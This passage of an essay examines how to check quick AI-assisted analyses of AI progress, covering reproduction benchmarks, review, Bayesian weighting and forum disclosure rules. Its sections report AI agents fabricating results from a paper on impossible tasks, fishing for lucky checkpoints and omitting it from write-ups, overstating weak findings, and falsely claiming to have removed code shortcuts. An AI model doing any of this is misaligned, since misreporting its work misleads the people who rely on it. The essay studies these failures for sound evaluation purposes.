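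| Code review | Reads the code and compares it with the write-up | Bugs, fallback values, unreported exclusions | Wrong values in the data file, earlier attempts that nobody kept |
| Source checking | Compares each number with its original source | Invented, outdated or mislabelled values | Anything the code does to the numbers afterwards |
| Re-analysis | Analyses the same data in another defensible way | Results that depend on one curve, starting date or error measure | Errors in the shared data |
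| Replication | Tests the claim on new data | Flukes, hand-picked results, curves that fit only the old data | The cause of a failure, and flaws that the new data share |

None of these checks tests the headline, which can still claim more than the measure covers.

Replication is often the most convincing check, but it is slow. New data on AI progress have to come from later models or from a benchmark the analyst didn't use. The other checks are possible on the day someone posts a graph, if the author shares the data and code. They also work better together. In the dispute over the hyperbolic trend, gjm found the mismatch by reading the code, but it took a re-analysis to show that fixing it reversed the conclusion.

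### Running the code again

Coding agents are now good at rerunning published analyses. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* introduced SocSci-Repro-Bench, a benchmark of 221 tasks from 54 papers. In a typical task, the agent receives a paper's data and code and must return a specific result, such as a coefficient. The researchers first ran the code three times by hand and kept only results that came out the same each time. They also included ten tasks with missing data or code, where the right answer is that the result can't be reproduced.

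Claude Code, running on Opus 4.6, got 93.4% of the tasks right, but it got every task right for only 78.0% of the papers. Codex, running on GPT-5.3-Codex, got 62.1% of the tasks right and got every task right for 35.8% of the papers. It failed to finish about 18% of the tasks, and about a quarter of the answers it gave were wrong. So when an agent reruns someone's code and gets a different number, the agent may have made the mistake.

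The researchers then gave the agents the published paper as well. In a further test, they added a confirmatory prompt with instructions to explore defensible alternatives and select results that "most closely align" with the paper.

| What the agent received | Claude Code, all tasks | Codex, all tasks | Claude Code, ten impossible tasks | Codex, ten impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 93.4% | 62.1% | 100% | 100% |
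| Data, code and paper | 94.5% | 65.4% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Data, code, paper and confirmatory prompt | 94.1% | 74.1% | 70.0% | 60.0% |

On the impossible tasks, the agents often took numbers from the paper and presented them as results. Claude Code scored 100% without the paper, 63.3% with it, and 70% with both the paper and the confirmatory prompt. The researchers blame the prompt for the drop from 100% to 70%, but having the paper had already lowered the score, and adding the prompt did no visible further harm. For Codex, the prompt seems to have mattered, although there were only ten tasks.

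Codex's higher score across all the tasks is also ambiguous. The prompt made it give up much less often, which the researchers interpreted as persistence. But on a task that can be reproduced, the published number is the right answer, so Codex may have gotten some of the extra correct answers by copying that number.

An agent asked to confirm that a post's doubling time is 3.6 months may report 3.6 months even if the data file is missing. Re-running the analysis is more informative if the agent doesn't know which number to expect.

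An agent that recognises a study may recall the result even if the number is hidden. On an older benchmark, Claude Code and Codex got every social science task right when they could see titles and authors. With those removed, Claude Code got 88.9% right and Codex 76.5%. Many agents have probably seen METR's best-known figures in training, so a match with those figures could come from memory.

### Errors that survive re-execution

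Re-execution can miss errors in a study's code, as the AI Replication Games showed. *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2025) describes the Games, a series of seven one-day events held in 2024. The organisers chose 12 published studies whose code they knew contained errors. Before the events, they reran the code for all 12 and reproduced every result they planned to assign, despite the errors.

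The organisers randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams of three kinds. Human-only teams couldn't use AI, AI-assisted teams could use ChatGPT freely, and AI-led teams had to work through ChatGPT without reading the article, data or code themselves. Each team had seven hours to reproduce a few results, find coding errors, and propose and run up to two robustness checks.

*AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Human-only teams reproduced the results 94% of the time, AI-assisted teams 91% and AI-led teams 37%. The AI-led teams also took longer, found fewer errors and proposed weaker robustness checks. In the 2025 paper, AI-assisted teams found an average of 0.4 more major errors than AI-led teams.

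The comparison between human-only and AI-assisted teams is more relevant to quick analyses, because most people who use a coding agent can still read the code. The two groups performed about equally on most measures, but the human-only teams found significantly more major errors. Perhaps people with an assistant read less of the code themselves, though the experiment can't show whether that was why.

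These results are partly outdated because the teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and ChatGPT's built-in interpreter ran Python while the studies' code was in R or Stata. In 2026, Claude Code reproduced 78% of papers with no human help, which suggests that the 37% is badly out of date, even though the papers and tasks were different. But SocSci-Repro-Bench doesn't test whether agents can find errors in code that runs, so its high scores don't show whether AI assistance still makes people miss major errors.

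### Why a reviewer can approve every run

Code review can also succeed on every analysis and still leave readers with a misleading picture. Suppose there are 100 defensible ways to measure whether AI progress sped up, and ten of them show that it doubled. Someone who wants that answer posts one of the ten. A reviewer who judges only the method would approve any of the 100, so

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{approval} \mid \text{hand-picked analysis})}{\Pr(\text{approval} \mid \text{analysis chosen in advance})} \approx 1.$$

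By Bayes' rule, approval then does not change the probability that the analysis was hand-picked. To learn more, the reviewer needs evidence that would differ depending on whether it was hand-picked, such as a log of the other 99 analyses or a plan written before the results came in.

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested this with 160 Claude Code agents on four disputed questions, including whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state and whether coffee is good for health. For each question, half the agents received a short statement of one belief and half an opposing one. All were told to analyse the data rigorously, and none were told to look for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 specifications in ten rounds and then reported one.

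An AI reviewer, Codex running on GPT-5.4, received a structured summary of each reported analysis and passed 137 of the 160 (86%). Human reviewers with doctoral-level statistical training judged 40 of them, with three reviewers for each, and a majority passed 31. The approved analyses still reached conflicting conclusions. On immigration, the gap between the two groups of agents was about 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. A smaller gap appeared even when Miao and colleagues shuffled the data to remove any real relationship.

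The agents' logs show that those with opposing beliefs got nearly the same results in the first round. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next. When two agents found small negative effects of immigration, the one with anti-immigration views took these as evidence, while the one with pro-immigration views suspected that differences between countries explained them and adjusted for those differences. Either reaction is reasonable, so a reviewer would have little to object to. The gap widened again when the agents chose which analysis to report.

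In Alizadeh's experiment on the same immigration question, stating a belief hardly moved the average estimate. One likely reason Miao's result differed is that Alizadeh's agents reported dozens of estimates per run, whereas Miao's had to pick one from a hundred. Most posts about AI progress similarly show only one graph.

A reviewer who sees the whole process can do better. The AI auditor used by Bertran and colleagues read each run's full transcript, including the code and intermediate results. This was useful because some agents in pilot runs had confidently reported results they had made up. The auditor passed 67% of the runs overall. It rejected 57% of those whose instructions encouraged p-hacking, compared with 23% of those with neutral instructions. But it judged each run separately, so someone could start twenty neutral runs and post only the one they liked, with a clean transcript.

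Balaji and colleagues wrongly attribute the 86% pass rate to Bertran's auditor. The figure comes from Miao, whose reviewer saw only summaries, so the error makes transcript review look much more lenient than it was. Balaji and colleagues disclose using Claude Code to write their program, but nothing indicates that AI caused this mistake. A reader could find it by checking the two papers, but not by rerunning the code.

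To detect selection, Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, the probability that another plausible analysis of the same data would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. They estimate it by having agents run and log many analyses. They applied it to the immigration study conducted by human teams, where 13.5% of the analyses had an m-value below 0.05 and 1.8% had one below 0.01. If the teams had drawn their analyses at random from the same distribution as the agents, about 5% and 1% would have fallen below those thresholds. The excess could come from selection or from people using methods that agents rarely choose.

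### Overstated results and honest failures

A reader who has only the write-up depends on what the agent included. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a method for training language models. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human method that neither model had seen.

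Both agents struggled and began repeating nearly identical training runs. Keeping the luckiest run can make a useless method look good, just as picking the largest of several estimates can exaggerate a speed-up. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable 5's write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them.

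Scoring the saved model again would probably have given a similar result, because it would have tested the same lucky version. Retraining the model from scratch would have been a better test, and reading the transcripts exposed the problem directly. Owen and Bye also found that Sol's method made training much slower. By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but 15% when they compared scores at similar training times and excluded the gains from reruns. Fable 5's method produced no real improvement.

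Agents can also be honest and still do poor research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had done all the engineering and supplied code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. But the agents had often dropped their more ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, then presented the negative results as substantial findings, which one of the original authors called "proof by example". Rerunning the code would not have revealed this problem, because it would have reproduced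 the same weak experiments.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Still, their main criticisms are specific, and AI reviewers raised many of the same ones. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims instead of running better experiments, partly because the serious criticisms were mixed with many minor ones.

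The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which recommended accepting early drafts. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) also concludes that this tool can't be trusted alone, and that reviewers who also see the underlying files can find more failures. The stricter AI reviewers may not have been good judges either. Both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

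Asking a model to review its own answer has mixed results. In a small test, KDnuggets' *I Asked ChatGPT to Analyze 3 Datasets* returned the model's answers to it and told it to verify everything. One review corrected a row count but approved a conclusion that was backwards. Another invented a correction that made a right answer wrong.

Human peer review doesn't guarantee reliability either. Kirgis and colleagues cite two experiments at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in which separate committees judged the same papers and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. NeurIPS also doesn't expect reviewers to check every line.

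### Understanding the result

Another check is whether the person posting an analysis can explain it. Data analysts can now easily lose track of what their code is doing. Someone who had to learn a statistical method before using it usually picked up some idea of when it fails, but with a coding agent, they can approve a method they have never heard of.

Suppose a graph shows the doubling time of AI time horizons shrinking sharply in January 2026. The code might contain no bug for a reviewer to find, and someone who doesn't understand the data would have no reason to question the graph. A person who does understand the data would ask whether METR's change of tasks that month explains the drop. Sutter's collaborator caught the error in his galaxy program in much the same way.

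A person can understand an analysis without writing its code. ErnestScribbler had AI write nearly all of the code but could still explain what each variation tested. Repeating an agent's fluent explanation is weaker evidence of understanding, because a person can do that without being able to tell whether it is right. A better test is whether they can predict how the result should change if, for example, they remove the latest model.

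A result is also hard to understand if nobody kept the code. In *Two Weeks of Working With Coding Agents on One Project*, a programmer who mostly used Claude Code reports that it almost never saved the code behind an analysis or table unless asked. Without the code, nobody can rerun or review the analysis. Asking for it later may not help, since the agent could write a new program that gives similar numbers but differs from the original.

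The same programmer asked an agent to remove a certain kind of shortcut from the code. The agent left some in but said it had removed them all. This is one person's experience with models from late 2025, and Kirgis's agents did supply their code. But reading an agent's description of its code is a poor substitute for reading the code.

### Does AI make checking cheaper too?

AI makes analyses cheaper to check as well as to produce. Miao's analyses each took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68. Someone could produce twenty for about $34 and post their favourite, but a sceptical reader could spend the same amount to see how widely the results vary. The LessWrong commenter who had Claude rerun METR's regression without the shortest tasks used AI to settle a specific doubt.

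Agents save the most effort when the checker already knows what to test. According to the programmer, agents were very good at finding problems once told where to look. When asked to inspect many items, Claude Code would examine one or two and then write a script for the rest, and the script could miss anything it wasn't written to look for. A reader who suspects the starting date can have an agent try ten others, but it is harder to get an agent to notice that the date may be a problem.

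A check is also less independent when the same model produced the analysis, given the stable preferences that Gao and Xiao found. A different model or a person may help if they don't start from the first agent's code.

People also have to decide which criticisms matter, and that has not become easy in the same way. Kirgis's agents had plenty of accurate criticism and made poor use of it. Owen and Bye say a person would need to check all the AI's research carefully, which reduces the value of delegating it.

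Quicker checks also require access to the evidence. Anyone can fit another curve to METR's published time horizons, but no AI agent can check the redacted evidence behind METR's assessment of Anthropic.

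## How much to believe an analysis, and what to ask of it first

How much a graph should change someone's mind depends on how likely they were to see it if its claim were false. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that AI progress has sped up, and then reads a post that shows acceleration. Because the data are noisy, a sound analysis would show acceleration 50% of the time if progress has sped up and 10% of the time if it hasn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of these probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, which is 0.5/0.1 = 5. A 20% chance means odds of 0.25, so the new odds are 1.25, or a probability of 56%.

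That assumes the analysis is sound, which a reader usually doesn't know. Suppose unsound analyses show acceleration half the time whether or not it is real, because bugs and lucky choices determine the result. If a share $s$ of such analyses is sound, the likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.1s + 0.5(1-s)} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.8s}.$$

| Share of analyses that are sound | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a post showing acceleration |
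|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5 | 56% |
| 95% | 4.2 | 51% |
| 80% | 2.8 | 41% |
| 60% | 1.9 | 32% |
| 0% | 1 | 20% |

The inputs are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. Even a modest share of unsound analyses produces most of the false alarms. If 60% of analyses are sound, an analysis has a 26% chance of showing acceleration that isn't there, and the unsound ones account for 20 of those 26 percentage points.

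Checking raises the share of analyses that are sound. If every sound analysis passes a check and half the unsound ones fail it, the sound share among those that pass rises from 60% to 75%, and the reader's belief rises to about 38%. For the sound share to reach 95%, the checks together would have to catch about 92% of unsound analyses. No single check is likely to do that, because each misses whole classes of error.

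People also choose which results to post. Suppose ten people each run a sound analysis on separate data, and a reader learns only that at least one of them found acceleration. That would happen 65% of the time if there were no acceleration and almost always if there were, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.5.

Evidence should also be able to lower a reader's belief. If 60% of analyses are sound, a post that finds no acceleration should reduce a 20% belief in acceleration to about 14%. Someone who responds only to alarming posts will become more alarmed whatever is true. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the reaction to METR's November assessment of Anthropic "suspiciously asymmetric". Among the evidence in the other direction, Tadepalli cites Google DeepMind, which has caught up on public benchmarks even though its reported research automation looks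 closer to OpenAI's than to METR's picture of Anthropic.

### Several posts from one dataset

Three independent posts, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.9, would raise the reader's probability from 20% to 64%. If the second and third only repeat the first one's data and choices, the probability should rise only to 32%. Most cases fall in between. Two people who write separate code to analyze METR's published horizons can rule out a bug in either program, but any flaw in the horizons affects both results.

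Something similar happened in the week after METR estimated that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled. *Crunch time is now more than ever* (Häggström, 2026) cites Cotra, the AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz and Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research. All four were responding to the same METR report. Shlegeris put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three and named the report as the main recent influence on that estimate.

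The experts also drew on each other's work. Shlegeris refers readers to Cotra's post for the modelling. Cotra thanks Ryan Greenblatt for help with it, and Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project for comments. A reader who counts four experts has seen only one measurement and a few overlapping models. The experts' judgement still adds some evidence, since any of them could have rejected the estimate, but much less than four separate measurements would.

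The same problem can occur inside a single forecast. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to predict when AI would surpass human AI researchers. Their main model, restricted to scenarios that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. Extrapolating Anthropic staff's reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028, and extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automation gave late 2027. The last two don't depend on the AECI slope, so they are a more informative check, but their data still come from the same company.

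How much a report should change someone's mind also depends on what they had already taken into account. Mowshowitz made only minor updates, partly because six weeks earlier Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5x. Greenblatt had much more reason to update on the same report, having expected 1.15x to 1.3x for the year.

Readers have to rely on METR's account of the redacted evidence. METR's staff saw far more than outsiders can, which is a reason to give their judgement weight. But METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

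### From a doubled pace to superintelligence within a year

Cotra's post of 6 November shows how one estimate can turn into a belief about takeoff. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. In a passage that Häggström quotes, Cotra takes the doubling at face value and assumes that AI's contribution grows smoothly. About a year's worth of progress took AI from a modest effect on research to doubling its pace. At the new pace, another year's worth takes six months and doubles the pace again. The next doublings take three months, then six weeks, and the total is

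$$6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 12 \text{ months}.$$

Taken literally, this extrapolation implies infinite capabilities within a year, and Cotra calls it naive. Cotra expects software efficiency to reach a limit, though probably one far beyond today's AI.

Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, this is the hyperbola with $q = 1$ again, and its end date is very sensitive to the starting estimate. Suppose a year's worth of progress raised the pace from 1 to $v$ times the old one. That is $\log_2 v$ doublings, so at the new pace the next doubling takes $1/(v \log_2 v)$ years. All the later ones together take as long again:

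$$\text{total} = \frac{2}{v \log_2 v} \text{ years}.$$

| Pace today | Where the figure comes from | Next doubling | All doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | Low end of METR's judgement | 24 months | About 4 years |
| 1.4x | METR's estimate with all developers | 18 months | About 3 years |
| 1.7x | AI's contribution alone, according to Lifland and colleagues | 9 months | 18 months |
| 2x | METR's central judgement, used by Cotra | 6 months | 1 year |
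| 3x | High end of METR's judgement | 2.5 months | 5 months |

Given METR's own uncertainty, the end date could therefore be anywhere from five months to four years away. "A year's worth of progress" is also ambiguous. METR's slope implies that the past year contained about two years of progress at the old pace. If the first doubling needed all of that progress, Cotra's one year becomes two.

The extrapolation also assumes that every doubling needs the same amount of progress. If each needs 1.5 times as much as the one before, the next doubling takes nine months instead of six, and the total rises from 12 months to 36. If each needs twice as much, the pace doubles only once a year and the extrapolation has no end date. Only one doubling has happened, so there is no data yet on how much progress the second one needs. Someone can be fairly confident in METR's estimate and still give little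 weight to the one-year date.

### What else has to be true

Suppose METR's estimate is exactly right. Getting from there to a forecast of superintelligence still takes several premises:

1. The extra AECI points reflect ability at real research, including the parts that no program can grade. Naam disputes this, using OpenAI's and Google's internal figures.
2. AI caused most of the speed-up. METR guesses about 80%.
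3. Further gains in capability keep adding research labour. Davidson takes METR's report as strong support for this, because labour seems to have grown surprisingly fast for the rise in index scores.
4. Extra labour keeps helping even if computing power doesn't grow faster too. Davidson updated only slightly here. The report counts against the view that labour barely helps by itself, but computing power could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace.
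5. Progress outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that this is likely for AI software, but examines fixed computing power as a major obstacle.
6. AI that surpasses people at AI research soon surpasses them at nearly everything else.
7. Nobody deliberately slows the process down. Lifland and colleagues state this assumption openly.

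If each premise has an 85% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all seven are true is 32%. Multiplying probabilities this way can mislead, because anyone can make a claim look unlikely by splitting it into more premises. Also, some of the premises could be false and superintelligence would still arrive, only later.

Tadepalli thinks the sixth premise matters most for disagreements about superintelligence. People with long timelines often expect AI to need data from fields outside AI research, which could be slow to collect. METR's report is no reason for them to change their minds about that, because METR studied whether AI is automating AI research. Lifland and colleagues' own forecasts are consistent with this doubt. All of them think AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, but they give only a 35 to 65% chance that it can do all white-collar work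 before 2028.

On the second premise, METR found that faster growth in training compute was not a big part of the explanation, but did not rule out computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more of it. (The opening doesn't mention AI use.) Tadepalli uses a model by Greenblatt in which

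$$\text{software progress} \propto (\text{labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{R\&D compute})^{0.45}.$$

Doubling software progress through labour alone requires about 3.5 times as much labour. If computing power also doubles, doubling labour is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

How to count the extra computing power is partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic may have bought it only because AI made its researchers more productive. The distinction still matters for extrapolation, because a company can't easily double its number of chips every few months, even if its AI models keep getting better.

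Davidson points out that rejecting the second premise doesn't eliminate the evidence for takeoff. If AI contributed little, the same research effort produced more progress than people expected, which makes the fifth premise more likely. The exception is if other inputs, such as hiring or computing power for experiments, also sped up, as Tadepalli suspects.

Tadepalli had earlier written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings. It took eight hours with AI, and Tadepalli says it would probably have taken a full working week without. The explainer showed that AI could speed up overall progress by about 1.6x if it made researchers seven times as fast. Tadepalli asked only later what a sevenfold speed-up would imply. In Greenblatt's model, it gives a gain of $7^{0.55}$, or about 2.9x, which losing 91% of the computing power for experiments would just cancel out. The model therefore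 implies that Anthropic should prefer losing 91% of that computing power to losing its best AI models, but Tadepalli doubts its researchers would agree.

When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to have frontier models instead of the older GPT-5.2, which implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. This probably understates AI's total effect, because the comparison was with an older model rather than with no AI. But Anthropic's higher figures come from informal Slack polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treats those as very loose evidence. Rerunning Tadepalli's first calculation would have confirmed the arithmetic, but the problem was whether the sevenfold input was believable.

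### What forum rules cover

Many of these analyses appear on forums whose rules about AI mostly concern prose. In March 2025, LessWrong told established users that they had to add significant value to AI-written text and vouch for all of it. As a rough guide, they should spend at least a minute on every 50 words and include nothing they hadn't verified or didn't understand. First-time writers could not use AI text.

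A new LessWrong policy, in place by mid-March 2026, requires text that AI wrote or substantially revised to go into labelled blocks, even if a person edited it afterwards. Software rejects posts that contain too much unlabelled AI text. The moderators argue that readers treat writing as testimony about what the author believes, and that AI text isn't such testimony. The policy exempts code, as well as facts and arguments that a person found with AI's help and put into their own words. It doesn't repeat the earlier instruction to leave out unverified information.

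The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, required authors to disclose AI writing until 3 July 2026. It now runs each post through an AI-text detector and labels the post as partly, mostly or almost entirely AI-written, or leaves it unlabelled. The policy also recommends checking the sources for statistics that an AI finds and discourages posting them unchecked, but it calls these recommendations rather than laws.

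| Policy | Text that AI wrote | Code, data and analysis |
|---|---|---|
| LessWrong, March 2025 | The author edits it and vouches for it | Nothing unverified or not understood |
| LessWrong, by mid-March 2026 | Labelled block | No label required |
| EA Forum, July 2026 | Automatic label | No label; checking statistics recommended |

Under both current policies, someone can have an agent collect the data, choose the curve and draw the graph, then describe the result in their own words and post it without a label. ErnestScribbler's robustness check would not have needed the disclosure it gave, because only its code was AI-written and the text was human. An analysis with AI-drafted paragraphs gets a label even if it was carefully checked. A commenter on the EA Forum policy also objected that someone could trust wrong AI research and still write the post in their own words.

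A broader argument for disclosing AI use rests on reasoning transparency, the norm of showing readers how an author reached a conclusion and how much work went into it. Many people in effective altruism already state how long they spent on a piece of research. Supporters say authors should disclose AI use too, because AI makes mistakes that look convincing and readers need to know where to be careful. Critics compare this to disclosing which word processor someone used, since the author is responsible for the claims either way. That comparison works when AI only checks spelling, but not when an agent chooses which models to leave out, because that choice can change the estimated doubling time.

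### Requirements that rise with the stakes

Neither forum links an author's obligations to how people will use the analysis. The scale below is a proposal, not an existing standard.

A check is worth doing if the harm it prevents outweighs the time it takes. If 40% of quick analyses are unsound and an hour's check catches half of those, the check finds a problem one time in five, so it is worth doing when an undetected error would waste more than five hours. An error in a private hunch about next year's models rarely wastes that much time. A post that a thousand people read for five minutes each takes up 83 hours before anyone acts on it.

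The author can usually check an analysis with the least effort, because they have the data file, the code and the agent's log. If they don't share these, every careful reader has to reconstruct them. Polished graphs now take minutes to make, so readers also can't judge an analysis by its appearance. These are reasons for the author to provide the evidence without being asked.

Finally, some checks need another person. An author can look up numbers and try other starting dates, but can't independently confirm their own judgement about which starting dates are reasonable. Having someone else check that judgement takes considerable effort, so it makes sense to require it only when a lot depends on the result.

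| Use | State AI use | Share data and code | Check sources | Show alternatives | Independent re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private hunch | Only if passing it on | Keep them | Newest values | Optional | No |
| Public post | For data, code, fitting and text | Yes | First and last values, plus a random few | At least one | No, but make it possible |
| Input to a forecast | Also what a person checked | Yes, with prompts and logs | Every value that affects the result | The whole spread | By at least one other person |
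| Input to policy | Same | Yes, or give reviewers confidential access | Every value | The whole spread, with the main specification fixed in advance | By people the author didn't choose |

Random spot checks can easily miss errors. If 3 of the 30 values in a table are wrong, checking five at random has a 43% chance of finding at least one error, and checking ten has a 72% chance. The first and last models in a trend are always worth checking because they affect the slope most.

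The most useful question to ask first is what the analysis would have shown if its claim were false. Forecasters can test this before they use the analysis. They could generate data in which progress is steady apart from realistic noise, give it to the same agent with the same request, and repeat this twenty times. If the agent reports acceleration in ten of the runs, its likelihood ratio can't be much above 2, because even if it caught every real acceleration, it would report acceleration only about twice as often when progress was accelerating as when it was steady.

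Forecasters should also write down which sources an analysis shares with the rest of their evidence, and what they would predict without the analysis. If several of their methods use METR's estimate, they can rerun them all with 1.3x and see how much the forecast changes.

The choice of specification can determine whether a company has to act. According to Cotra, one threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published safety commitments, applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is plausibly the reason. Anthropic has said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, while Cotra thinks it has already done so. METR's interval, from 1.5x to 2.8x, includes values above and below 2x. The main specification should therefore be fixed before anyone sees the scores, because someone who chooses the baseline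 or the set of models afterward can choose whether the threshold appears to be met.

METR carried out an independent review at this level in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had access to a private version of the report and other internal data. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. When confidentiality prevents open data, this kind of review is a reasonable substitute, though readers still have to trust the reviewer.

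### Objections

Such requirements take time, and quick analyses are useful mainly because they are quick. For a public post, the extra time should be small. An author can state how AI was involved in one sentence, and an agent can save its code as it works. An author in a hurry can also post a graph marked "unchecked" and add the checks later. Lifland and colleagues did something like this when they warned of possible modelling errors, which lets readers lower their confidence in the meantime.

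Delay is a more serious problem for policy. METR's assessment took eleven weeks, and in Cotra's naive extrapolation the pace of progress doubles again in about 26 weeks. A government that waited for a second team to repeat the assessment could lose much of the time it had left to respond. The requirements should therefore depend on how reversible a decision is. Mowshowitz supports a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. A subpoena would need much less certainty than a permanent restriction, because it would do limited harm if the acceleration turned out to be exaggerated and would help settle whether it was.

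Disclosing AI use is useful because checkers then know to look for problems such as invented values or silent fallbacks, and to consider that someone could have tried many specifications with little effort. Some people object that requiring this disclosure is a double standard, since people made the same errors long before coding agents existed. That is a good reason to apply every other requirement equally to human work, because a wrong release date or a hand-picked starting point does the same damage whoever introduced it.

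Disclosure can also penalise honest authors. If readers assume that a labelled post is careless, careful authors who disclose their AI use will lose readers, and careless authors will learn to hide theirs. The EA Forum saw signs of this under its manual rule. Some low-effort AI posts began with a claim that the author had substantially edited them, while other people wrote disclosures they didn't need. The Forum's automatic labels don't depend on authors being honest about their prose, but a text detector can't detect who chose the data behind a graph, so authors still have to disclose AI use in analysis themselves.

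A more detailed statement than "AI-assisted", such as "Claude wrote the code; I checked all 14 values against METR's table", would reduce the penalty because it gives readers a reason to trust the analysis as well as a reason to doubt it. Sharing the code also helps, because readers can judge its quality whether or not the author's account of AI use is true.

Public correction can't replace the requirement to share code, because it depends on that code being available. In the EA Forum discussion, one commenter expected votes to sort good research from bad, because readers can judge an argument from the outside. That may be true of arguments, but readers can't see from a graph that three rows are missing. gjm could correct the hyperbolic trend only because its author had shared the code.

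Corrections can also come too late. Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts five days after METR's assessment, and Tadepalli's argument about computing power for experiments came twelve days after that. Anyone who changed their plans in the first week did so before seeing Tadepalli's argument, whether or not it is right.
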